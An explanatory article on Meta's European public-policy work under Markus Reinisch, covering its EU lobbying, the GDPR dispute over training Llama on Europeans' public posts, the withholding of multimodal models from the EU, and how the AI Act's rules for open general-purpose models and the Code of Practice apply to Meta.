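# Markus Reinisch, Meta's European policy chief, on the EU AI Act and open models

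## Who Markus Reinisch is and what he does for Meta

Markus Reinisch is Meta's vice president of public policy for Europe and represents the company before European Union institutions and national governments. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops the Llama AI models. Reinisch joined in 2018. Since then, the EU has passed a series of laws aimed at large technology companies, including its first law on artificial intelligence, and Meta has contested parts of several of them.

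Two EU laws matter most for Meta's AI business. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal ground for processing personal data and gives people rights over data about them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties that take effect in stages and increase with the risk of a use or model. Part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), such as OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Meta made its name in AI by releasing Llama as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, though the licence may restrict their use.

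### Career

Reinisch came to Meta from telecommunications. A conference biography, 5G Italy's *Markus Reinisch*, lists a law degree from the University of Vienna, a master's in law from Warwick, and policy posts at Deloitte Consulting, Orange, Colt and Vodafone. The early dates come from a weaker source, an entry in an online staff directory. The Org's *Markus Reinisch* lists him as a consultant at Deloitte from 1998 to 2001, a regulatory manager at Orange until 2004, and director of group regulatory development at Colt in 2006 and 2007. His last job at Vodafone was global public policy director.

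Telecoms is good preparation for this kind of work, because regulators there decide who may use which frequencies and on what terms rivals get access to a network. His later work at Meta put him at odds with his old employers. In 2022 operators including Vodafone and Orange wanted the big online platforms to help pay for telecom networks, and that June Meta discussed how to finance them with the staff of Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner.

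He joined Facebook, now Meta, in March 2018, according to the American Council on Germany, two months before the GDPR began to apply. His first remit covered Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In 2022 he also took on the company's economic policy strategy, and 5G Italy gives his title as vice president for "Public Policy Europe and Global Economic Policy". He appears to still hold the European post. Reinisch's *Can Europe Seize the AI Moment?* (2026), a speech Meta published that April, carries the byline "VP of Public Policy, Europe", and there has been no public sign since of a departure or a successor.

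### The job and the people above him

Reinisch's biographies describe his job as managing regional policy strategy and "key relationships with senior policy stakeholders". Those stakeholders are mainly European commissioners and their cabinets (the small personal staffs that advise them), members of the European Parliament, and national ministers. Running the European business is a separate post, which Meta gave to Derya Matras, who answers to the head of the company's global business group (Meta, 2024). Before Meta can argue a point with policymakers, it has to work out how a draft clause would affect its products and agree on a position. Ania Helseth, a policy colleague of Reinisch's, described this to the law firm Hogan Lovells as a cross-functional effort. She added that companies with global products want the laws of different regions to match as closely as possible.

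LobbyFacts, a website that republishes the EU's register of lobbyists, counted 222 meetings between Meta and senior European Commission officials from November 2014 to the spring of 2024. Subjects included online fraud, child safety, data protection and disinformation, and AI came up often in 2023. In June of that year, Meta met Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, in San Francisco. On 30 November it discussed AI with a member of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's cabinet, and a day later it discussed the AI Act with an adviser to Vice-President Věra Jourová. Negotiators settled the main terms of the Act the following week. The entries name the officials but not Meta's staff, so they do not show which meetings Reinisch attended.

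National governments matter too, because they negotiate EU laws in the Council. Helen McEntee, Ireland's foreign minister, met a Meta delegation on 4 June 2026, four weeks before Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency. PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital marketing, reported that she mentioned competitiveness and "reducing unnecessary regulatory complexity" in her post about the meeting. She did not name anyone from Meta.

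Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who also joined in 2018, was Meta's most senior policy figure for most of Reinisch's time there. Clegg took charge of all policy matters in 2022, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews, and from then on answered directly to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In January 2025 he announced that he would hand over to his deputy, Joel Kaplan. Kaplan had been deputy chief of staff for policy in George W. Bush's White House before joining Meta in 2011, and Meta's *Joel Kaplan* gives his present title as chief global affairs officer. None of the biographies makes clear whether Reinisch reports to Kaplan directly or through someone else.

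Kaplan's department is no longer the only part of Meta that deals with governments. Dina Powell McCormick, a former adviser to Donald Trump, became Meta's president in January 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta*, describes her main task as expanding AI infrastructure, including through partnerships with governments to build and finance it.

### The size of the operation

Meta declares more spending on EU lobbying than any other company. Based on the register as of 11 May 2026, *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the campaign group LobbyControl, puts Meta at "€10 million+" a year, ahead of Amazon at €9 million, Apple at €8 million and Microsoft at €7 million. Only the European chemical industry's trade association declared more, at €12.29 million. Meta's lead over Amazon is small, and Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual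 EU firm*, cites a Financial Times analysis from the autumn that put both companies at close to €10 million.

LobbyControl also reports that Meta's budget has grown by 135% since 2020. That is the increase if the budget rose from €4.25 million to exactly €10 million, but the real increase could be larger because the top band in the register has no upper limit.

The companies reported all these numbers themselves. LobbyControl, which campaigns for a binding register with penalties, considers the present one full of errors. Among 189 declarations of €1 million or more, it found at least 16 that looked implausibly high, and it suspects other large lobbies of declaring too little. Meta states in its 2024 entry that it leaves out employees who spend 5% or less of their time on lobbying. The figures are reliable enough for a rough ranking and for the trend, but not for much finer comparisons.

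The most recent detailed head-count available, from LobbyFacts in May 2024, shows 41 people at Meta whose lobbying added up to 18.45 full-time jobs. Ten lobbied full-time, while 24 spent a quarter of their time or less on it. Seven held passes to the European Parliament. In 2023 Meta also paid 14 outside firms, with the largest contract worth between €400,000 and €500,000. It listed memberships or sponsorships at dozens of organisations, including the employers' federation BusinessEurope, the tech association CCIA and think tanks such as Bruegel. An official in Brussels can therefore hear an argument that Meta favours from several organisations other than Meta.

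Meta gives Parliament at least as much attention as the Commission. According to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), which summarises an analysis by LobbyControl and its partner Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta held the most meetings with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025. Technology lobbyists raised AI more than any other subject.

### His words and the company's

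Two signed texts set out Reinisch's views in his own words. One is a February 2022 blog post on data transfers, and the other is his March 2026 speech on Europe's place in the AI race, which Meta published the following month. Most of the company's better-known statements on AI in Europe came from others. Clegg argued that the EU was holding back advances in AI, according to Engadget's *Nick Clegg is leaving Meta after 7 years overseeing its policy decisions*. Irish Examiner's *Meta 'won't shy' from calling Trump if EU digital rules target company* reports that Kaplan told an audience in Munich in February 2025 that Meta would respect European law but "point out when we think we've been treated unfairly". In Meta (2026), a corporate submission to the Commission dated 11 March 2026, the company called Europe's regulatory framework "a primary cause" of Europe's digital decline.

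Reinisch may well have helped to shape such positions, as that would be his job, but this does not make the sentences his. Even the texts he signed appeared on Meta's website and state Meta's views. The 2022 post uses "we" throughout.

### "Meta Is Absolutely Not Threatening to Leave Europe"

The post concerned a legal problem older than the dispute over AI. Meta's services move the personal data of Europeans to the United States, and the GDPR permits this only if the data stay adequately protected there. Meyer (2022), in *Meta’s European warning wasn’t a threat*, a column for Fortune, explains why that is hard to guarantee. American surveillance law gives intelligence agencies access to foreigners' data on the servers of American companies, and the companies cannot refuse. European law treats privacy as a fundamental right, so an agency needs an exceptional reason to look, and people need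 a way to complain and have it stopped. The Commission twice approved an arrangement meant to bridge the gap, and the EU's Court of Justice twice struck it down: Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in July 2020. (Reinisch's post places the second ruling in "last summer", which is a year out.)

In its annual report for American investors, filed in early February 2022, Meta warned, in Meyer's paraphrase, that it might have to stop offering its core services in the EU if it had no solid legal basis for data transfers. Many newspapers and commentators took this as an ultimatum, and some told Meta to go ahead and leave.

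Reinisch replied within days in *Meta Is Absolutely Not Threatening to Leave Europe*. He first explained that publicly traded companies are legally required to tell investors about material risks, and that this was one. Meta had mentioned data transfers in its earnings reports since at least the second quarter of 2018, and had described the risk to its European services in each of the previous four quarters. At least 70 other companies, ten of them European, had also raised the risks around data transfers in their filings. "We have absolutely no desire to withdraw from Europe; of course we don't," Reinisch wrote. He ended the post by asking for progress on a replacement for Privacy Shield.

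Reinisch's argument depends on a difference between disclosing a risk and making a threat, which he never defines. Someone making a threat says what they will choose to do unless they get their way, while a risk disclosure describes what may happen if other people, here judges and regulators, make a decision the company cannot control. The best evidence that the filing was a risk disclosure is that Meta had printed the warning for a year before it caused an uproar, since a threat that goes unnoticed for that long puts little pressure on anyone.

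His other evidence is weaker. Seventy companies had written about data transfers, but he does not say how many of them had warned that they might have to shut down services in Europe. He also takes for granted that Meta "relies on data transfers" to run a global service, though that reliance is partly a result of how Meta built its systems. Keeping European data in Europe would have been expensive, and perhaps useless, because American agencies can make demands of American companies wherever the servers are. But he does not discuss that option, and a reader who thinks Meta had it will find the warning less innocent.

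Meyer, who wrote that he does not often sympathise with Meta, accepted the distinction. Gene Munster of the investment firm Loup was more suspicious. He called Zuckerberg "a shrewd operator" on CNBC and said he could imagine him pausing the service for a week so that small businesses would feel the loss and lawmakers would hear about it. Meyer answered that such a pause would sway nobody. The GDPR was already law and nobody was about to revise it. The Commission wanted to help but could not keep approving arrangements that the court then annulled, and the data protection authorities would resent the pressure. He thought that if Meta wanted to lobby anyone, it should lobby Washington to change the surveillance laws.

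This is persuasive about whether a threat would have worked, but less so about whether Meta welcomed the alarm. Munster was guessing what Zuckerberg might do next, and the wording of a filing cannot settle that. Reinisch could truthfully deny a threat and still use the attention to ask for a new transfer agreement, as he did in his last paragraph.

The Commission adopted the successor to Privacy Shield in July 2023, and Facebook and Instagram stayed in the EU. But a year later Meta withheld new versions of Llama from the EU, saying the bloc's rules were too uncertain.

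## European users' data and the Llama models withheld from Europe

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its language models on what European adults post publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It began notifying users on 22 May, and by 10 June it had sent more than two billion in-app notices and emails. The change to its privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June.

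*Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024) set out Meta's plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts, comments, and photos with their captions. Meta would exclude private messages between friends and family, and everything from the accounts of Europeans under 18. Fratta, who worked on Meta's privacy policy, argued that models trained without Europeans' public content would misunderstand regional languages and cultures. He added that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

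On 6 June, the privacy group noyb had filed complaints against Meta in ten EU countries and Norway. noyb (2024) asked the authorities there to use an urgency procedure in the GDPR, which lets a national regulator provisionally halt the use of data. The group's chairman is Max Schrems, whose lawsuits brought down both Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield.

On 14 June, Meta announced in an update to Fratta's post that it would delay the training, as the DPC had asked on behalf of the European authorities. It also called off the European launch of Meta AI, its chatbot assistant, because without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience". Carter reported in *Meta Delays AI Training in Europe Following Regulatory Concern* that the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had also asked for a pause.

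The Data Protection Commission (DPC) later described the same events a little differently in its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). It said it had found "a number of issues" with the plan and told Meta about them, after which Meta informed it of the pause. Neither account mentions a formal order, and no regulator had yet ruled on whether the training would be lawful.

### Consent or the right to object

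Meta relied on "legitimate interest", one of the six legal grounds in the GDPR, rather than consent, the best known, which would have required users to agree beforehand. Legitimate interest requires no permission, but a company using it has to pursue a lawful interest, need the data for it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. People can object, but the company can use their data until they do. By noyb's count, the plan affected some 400 million European users. Most of them would never open a form to consent or object, so the choice of ground largely determined how much data Meta would get.

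noyb argued that the law left Meta no such choice. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had rejected legitimate interest as a ground for Meta's use of personal data in advertising, and noyb thought the case for undefined "AI technology" was weaker still. It also complained that the objection form was hard to find, required a login and asked for personal reasons. Nor did users seem to have any way of getting their data out again once Meta had trained on them. Finally, the GDPR does not accept legitimate interest for sensitive data, such as political opinions or religious beliefs, and noyb recalled that Meta had said it could not separate such data from the rest.

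The comparison with advertising is not decisive, because the legal test requires weighing a particular use against its effects on people. Using public posts to learn how Europeans write is less intrusive than profiling each of them to sell advertisements. Fratta similarly wrote that the models look for patterns and do not try to identify anyone. Sensitive data is a harder problem for Meta, because the GDPR's exception covers only what people have plainly made public about themselves, and they also post about the politics, religion and health of others.

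The two sides also described the plan differently. noyb read the new privacy policy as covering nearly everything Meta had collected since 2007, including private images and tracking data, while Fratta wrote only about public content. Both could be right, because a policy can permit more than a company intends to do. Schrems therefore wanted the policy to state the limits. After the pause, he complained in The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* that Meta had not changed the policy and so had made no legally binding commitment.

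Meta felt that the regulators had changed their minds at the last moment. It had informed them in March and acted on the DPC's feedback, but they stopped it twelve days before the planned start. Schrems replied that Meta had "every option to roll out AI based on valid consent" and called its statement "collective punishment" for Europeans who insisted on their rights.

Asking for consent would have removed much of the legal doubt, but few people bother to opt in, and someone who posts a photo cannot consent for the friends in it. But Meta had chosen a legal ground on which it had lost in court a year earlier, and Norway's data protection authority had called the plan's legality "doubtful" two days before noyb filed its complaints. Meta could reasonably complain about the timing of the request, though it had plenty of warning that someone would object.

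### The July announcement and the campaign that followed

In July 2024 Meta extended the dispute from its own apps to the models it gives to other developers. Axios' *Meta won’t bring future multimodal AI models to EU* reported that the company would withhold its next multimodal model, and later ones, from customers in the EU. Multimodal models handle images, sound or video as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". A spokesperson confirmed the decision to Kroet (2024) on 18 July, in *Meta stops EU roll-out of AI model due to regulatory concerns*. According to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, Meta wanted to avoid charges, bans or fines under privacy law. The Llama 3.1 models, which processed only text, stayed available in the EU.

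The DPC had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts. That request did not cover the release of finished models, so the decision to withhold them was Meta's own. But in August, Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the chief executive of Spotify, wrote in The Economist that under the current uncertainty Meta "won't be able to" release models such as multimodal Llama (*Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI*, 2024). They warned that European organisations would miss the latest open technology and that European citizens would be "left with AI built for someone else".

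Their main example was the GDPR, which was meant to give Europe one set of rules. They complained that national regulators could not agree on how to apply it, and said Meta had to delay its training "not because any law has been violated" but because the regulators had not decided how to proceed. No authority had found a violation, but the DPC had concerns of its own about the plan, so the regulators' disagreement was not the only obstacle.

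An open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, followed on 19 September with 49 signatories, including the heads of Ericsson, SAP, Spotify and Klarna. They warned that Europe would miss out on open models and multimodal ones, and blamed "inconsistent regulatory decision making", especially by the data protection authorities. The letter does not mention the AI Act. heise online's *Open letter* judged that Meta had largely driven the initiative, and quoted a passage promoting Meta's assistant as "on track to become the most used AI assistant in the world".

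The signatories asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" that would "enable European data to be used in AI training". A quick and clear ruling that Meta needed consent would have given them certainty, but it would not have met the second part of the request.

Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the letter for the company. Fratta wrote the post on training, and unnamed spokespeople announced that Meta would withhold the models. Reinisch signed none of these texts and does not seem to have commented publicly on the pause or the models, although both concerned his region.

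### Whom the Llama terms shut out

Meta released Llama 3.2, its first Llama family with models that could process images, a few days after the open letter. It put the European exception in the acceptable use policy that accompanies the licence. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 with the same clause. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, the rights to its multimodal models "are not being granted to you if you are an individual domiciled in" the EU, or a company with its principal place of business there. Without those rights, which cover using, copying, modifying and distributing the models, a European developer could not lawfully run them. Meta also blocked access on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes a notice on the Llama 3.2 pages there, which said that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU".

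The restriction did not apply to end users of finished products. Under the rules in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a software company based in Munich could not build anything with these models, but a company based in Boston could. The Boston company could have programmers in its own Munich office do the work and could sell the result to customers in Munich. If one of those programmers wanted to use the model for a private project, the restriction applied. The Boston company also could not involve an EU-based affiliate in developing or distributing the product.

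The policy therefore mainly disadvantaged European developers, whom Zuckerberg and Ek had said they wanted to help. European consumers could still use products built on the models if a foreign company made them. Concern for privacy doesn't explain this distinction well, because if Meta had trained a model unlawfully on personal data, a product from Boston would bring that model into Europe just as one from Munich would. Perhaps Meta wanted to avoid supplying the models in the EU itself and leave that risk to others, but neither the policy nor the FAQ gives a reason.

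The clause's effect varied by version. Llama 3.3 had it too, and a Hugging Face user, ptrdvn, worried about it in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*. Meta's account replied that the restriction did not apply because Llama 3.3 handled only text. All the Llama 4 models that Meta released were multimodal, so the clause shut European developers out of the whole family.

### How the training resumed

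In the same month as the open letter, the DPC asked for a formal opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national privacy regulators. This was a step towards the harmonised answer that the signatories wanted. EDPB (2024) lists the four questions: when an AI model counts as anonymous, how a company can justify legitimate interest when developing a model, how it can do so when deploying one, and what follows if the training was unlawful.

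In its opinion, adopted on 17 December 2024, the Board accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal ground for training, but left national authorities to judge each case. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird welcomed the confirmation but had hoped for more practical answers.

Meta welcomed the opinion as having "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Meta just revived plans to train AI models with European user data*. The Board could not have affirmed that, because it answered general questions and did not examine Meta's plan. The opinion did support Meta on the most important point of principle, because the Board rejected the view that consent was required.

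Meta then launched its assistant before it resumed training. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced in March that Meta AI would reach 41 European countries, with a chat function in six languages. "It's taken longer than we would have liked," the company wrote, blaming Europe's "complex regulatory system". McKay, in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, noted that Meta had not trained this version on any data from EU users.

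The following month, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would now train on adults' public posts and comments, and on what people asked Meta AI. The DPC reviewed the revised plan, consulted the other regulators and made recommendations. It said in a statement on 21 May 2025 that Meta had made the objection form easier to use and available inside its apps, given users more notice, added filters and removed identifying details from the data. The DPC also required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well these safeguards worked. Several of the changes met complaints that noyb had made a year earlier, but Meta still did not ask for consent, which had been noyb's main complaint.

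Opponents tried to stop the training before it began. noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May, and Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council, wrote to Meta that the company had not shown that it needed the data or that its interests outweighed users' rights. A German consumer organisation sought an injunction from the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, which refused it on 23 May. After the brief review usual in urgent cases, the court found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because the posts were already public and users could object or make them private. Training began on 27 May. The Commission has since proposed writing this use of legitimate interest into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify EU digital laws.

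### How much of the delay regulation explains

Meta blamed regulation for delays to the training, the assistant and the multimodal models. The case is strongest for the training. Meta was ready to start in June 2024, regulators asked it to wait, and it began eleven months later. The law involved was the GDPR. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, after the pause had begun, and its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until a year later.

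The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and never adopted the AI Act. Meta paused there too, then changed its approach to satisfy the ICO and, as ITPro reported, went ahead, announcing the restart in September 2024, three months after the pause. Since the two privacy laws are almost the same, the difference in outcome must lie mainly in how regulators applied them. Meta had to satisfy only one authority in Britain, while in the EU the DPC consulted its counterparts in other countries and waited for a joint opinion. That supports Zuckerberg and Ek's complaint that regulators could not agree, but it suggests the problem was much more the procedure than the text of the GDPR.

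The evidence is weaker for the Meta AI assistant. Meta said in June 2024 that it could not launch the assistant without training on local data, but nine months later it launched it without that training. Regulators had delayed the training, but it was Meta's choice to make the launch depend on it. In Meta's defence, the first European version had fewer features than the American one, so the company may have believed it was second-rate.

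Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal models is the hardest to explain. Uncertainty about the GDPR was a plausible reason in July 2024, but Meta kept the restriction in Llama 4, months after the EDPB opinion that Meta believed had settled the matter. IO+, a Dutch technology site, suggested that the AI Act was the reason. That would be consistent with the restriction never having applied to British companies. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models also cover text-only models, so they do not explain why Meta restricted only models that process images. Meta may also have simply carried the restriction over from one version to the next.

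Later releases make the AI Act a less convincing reason for withholding models from Europe. In August 2026, a year after those duties began to apply, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open multimodal models small enough to run on a laptop. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open-source AI on the same day. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the models come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants its rights worldwide, so developers in Europe can use them on the same terms as those in the United States. Meta's FAQ still contains the older restriction on Llama 4.

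Europeans now wait less for Meta's own products as well. Meta AI reached the EU well over a year after its American launch, while Muse, an agent that can manage email, calendars and purchases, took three months. iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) dates Muse's American launch to 8 September 2026 and its British launch to November. Meta opened the service to adults in the EU on 7 December. Meta does not train on interactions that contain private messages, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). The default setting allows training on other conversations with Muse until the user switches it off.

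## The AI Act's rules for open models and the Code of Practice

While Meta was negotiating with privacy regulators over training data, the EU was preparing to regulate the finished models. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges, so they apply to Meta when it posts a model for free download. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Models with about a billion parameters typically reach that level, and most Llama models are far larger.

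### What open models are spared

The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives every provider four duties. It must document how it trained and tested the model and show this to regulators on request. It must tell companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for those companies to comply with the Act. It must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including a way to detect when rights holders have opted their works out of automated copying. It must also publish a summary of the training content.

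The first two duties do not apply if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. A provider from outside the EU then also need not appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that publication already makes such a model transparent. The other two duties remain because publication does not reveal what went into the training or how the developer handled copyright. They include the disclosures about training data that many AI companies would most like to avoid.

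### The compute threshold and Llama 3.1

Even this limited relief ends when a model poses systemic risk. Under Article 51, that category includes models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

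For large language models of the usual design, the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation: six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments on which a developer trains the model. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family:

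6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly four times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model in the same family, trained on about as much text, took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Meta released both under the same licence, but the Act presumes a systemic risk only for the larger one.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It cannot base this argument on safeguards it has added. The standard rises as AI improves, so Meta might well succeed with Llama 3.1 405B today, even though it was a leading open model in 2024. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission is also reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations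 under the AI Act*.

### Duties that continue after release

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of systemic-risk models four more duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Article 55 makes no exception for open models.

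In February 2025, Meta's Joel Kaplan criticized the draft Code of Practice, which explains how to meet these duties, complaining that the EU was adding "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*, 2025). He did not list the hurdles in the remarks Stieffatre quotes, but some are easy to see. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, suspend a user, or correct a fault for everyone at once. Once Meta has posted a model's weights, it cannot see what people do with their copies or update them. Anyone with modest computing power can also retrain a copy to remove its safety training.

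The guidelines shift little responsibility to the people who make such changes. A developer who modifies a model generally takes over a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission reasons that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of such large modifications, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

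But released weights cannot be recalled. OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model the same day it finds a dangerous flaw, while a developer of open models has to find such flaws before release. The transparency that justifies the exemption also does not make a very capable model less dangerous. Meta would have a good case against duties that assume it still controls a model after release, such as protecting weights from theft when anyone may download them. It would have a weaker case against evaluation and risk assessment, which it can carry out before release.

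Kaplan's use of "Western" is harder to justify, because a Chinese company that puts a model on the EU market has the same duties as Meta. His complaint would be fair only if the EU enforced those duties less strictly against Chinese developers.

### Whether Llama is open source

Meta calls Llama open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of the term, disagrees because Llama's licence restricts who may use the models and for what. In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament took up the complaint in a letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*. They objected that Meta prohibited the use of Llama to train other AI systems and made anyone who built a highly successful system on it negotiate a special licence, and wrote that such AI was "only free and open until a business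 wants to compete with them".

The first objection was out of date, because since Llama 3.1 Meta has allowed developers to train other models with Llama if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. The second was more accurate. The clause requires a separate licence from companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. It therefore affects Meta's largest rivals more than a start-up that later does well, but it still restricts who may use the model. The members of Parliament also complained about missing information on training data, which matters less for the exemption because Article 53 does not require developers to publish their data to qualify.

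The Commission published its guidelines in July and largely gave the letter's signatories what they wanted. To count as free and open-source, a licence has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The developer may verify users' identities and forbid uses that would seriously endanger the public, as long as these limits are proportionate and do not discriminate. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes extra licensing requirements above a certain number of monthly users. The guidelines do not name Llama, but Llama's licence has such a clause, and the multimodal versions also exclude developers based in the EU.

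No Llama model under that licence, however small, qualifies for the exemption on the Commission's reading. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind Meta and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The practical burden on Meta seems modest, since it already publishes long technical papers about the models it would have to document. The harm to its reputation may matter more, because Meta has built much of its case in Europe on being the open alternative.

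### The Code of Practice

The Act describes most of these duties in only a sentence or two. The voluntary Code of Practice is meant to show providers in more detail how to fulfil them. Independent experts chosen by the Commission began drafting it in July 2024, and the first round had nearly 1,400 participants. The final version came out in July 2025, after the legal deadline of 2 May. It contains 40 measures, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament.

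The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter covers the documentation duties, and the copyright chapter contains five measures for respecting rights holders. Both are for all GPAI providers. The safety and security chapter is about managing systemic risks, so it is relevant only to companies with the most advanced models, although others may sign it.

Kaplan, not Reinisch, announced Meta's position on the Code. At a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, he called the draft "unworkable and infeasible". Kroet's *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive* quotes him as saying that the draft went beyond the AI Act and that Meta would not sign it as it stood. On 18 July he announced that Meta would not sign the final version either. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he said in a statement reported in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code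 of Practice*. He objected to "legal uncertainties" and to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and shared the concerns of European companies asking for more time.

Kaplan's statement did not identify any of these measures, so his claim is hard to test. Because the Code is meant to add detail to the Act, its greater length does not show that it goes further. A measure goes beyond the Act only if a company could ignore it and still fulfil its legal duties. One of the copyright measures shows how hard this can be to judge. Signatories promise that their web crawlers, the programs that collect training text, will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. The Act does not mention robots.txt, which was not designed for copyright. But the Act requires providers to identify and respect reservations of rights, "including through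 state-of-the-art technologies", and a crawler that ignored the most common way of expressing them would hardly do that. Rights holders complain that robots.txt gives them too few options, so from their point of view the measure is too weak.

In January 2025, eight digital industry associations had made the same complaint as Meta, and some technology companies repeated it about the final text. But Marcelin and Apraxine note that others welcomed the last round of changes as improvements, while Kaplan's criticism in July was much the same as in February.

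### Who signed and what refusing changes

The Commission answered that companies can choose whether to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act. On 1 August 2025 its AI Office and the representatives of the member states declared the Code an adequate way to show compliance. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

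Kroet reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list. Mistral and Google both release open-weight models, so the Code must be workable for at least some companies that do. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. If Meta objected to only part of the Code, it could have signed the rest, but it refused all three chapters.

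Refusing to sign the Code doesn't change Meta's legal duties, but it changes how Meta has to prove that it fulfils them. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine for a company that has carried out its commitments. A company that has not signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests comparing them with the Code's measures, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

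This gives Kaplan's objection more force than the word "voluntary" suggests. If the Code contains demands that go beyond the Act, a company that refuses to sign still has to explain why it does not meet them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers before the AI Office, seems to take a similar view. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Strictly speaking, a company has to comply with the Act, not the chapters. Meta can insist on that difference, but it will need to do so for each measure, which Kaplan's statement did not attempt.

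### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

The models that Meta has released since then have a better claim to the exemption than Llama, at least at the small end. Apache 2.0, the licence of Muse Glimmer, grants all the rights that the Commission's test requires. Meta made its 30-billion-parameter model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. Under the guidelines, the compute that went into training the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total. By the Commission's formula, Glimmer would cross the threshold only if Meta had trained it on more than 55 trillion tokens, over three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. (Any compute spent on generating private training data would come on top.)

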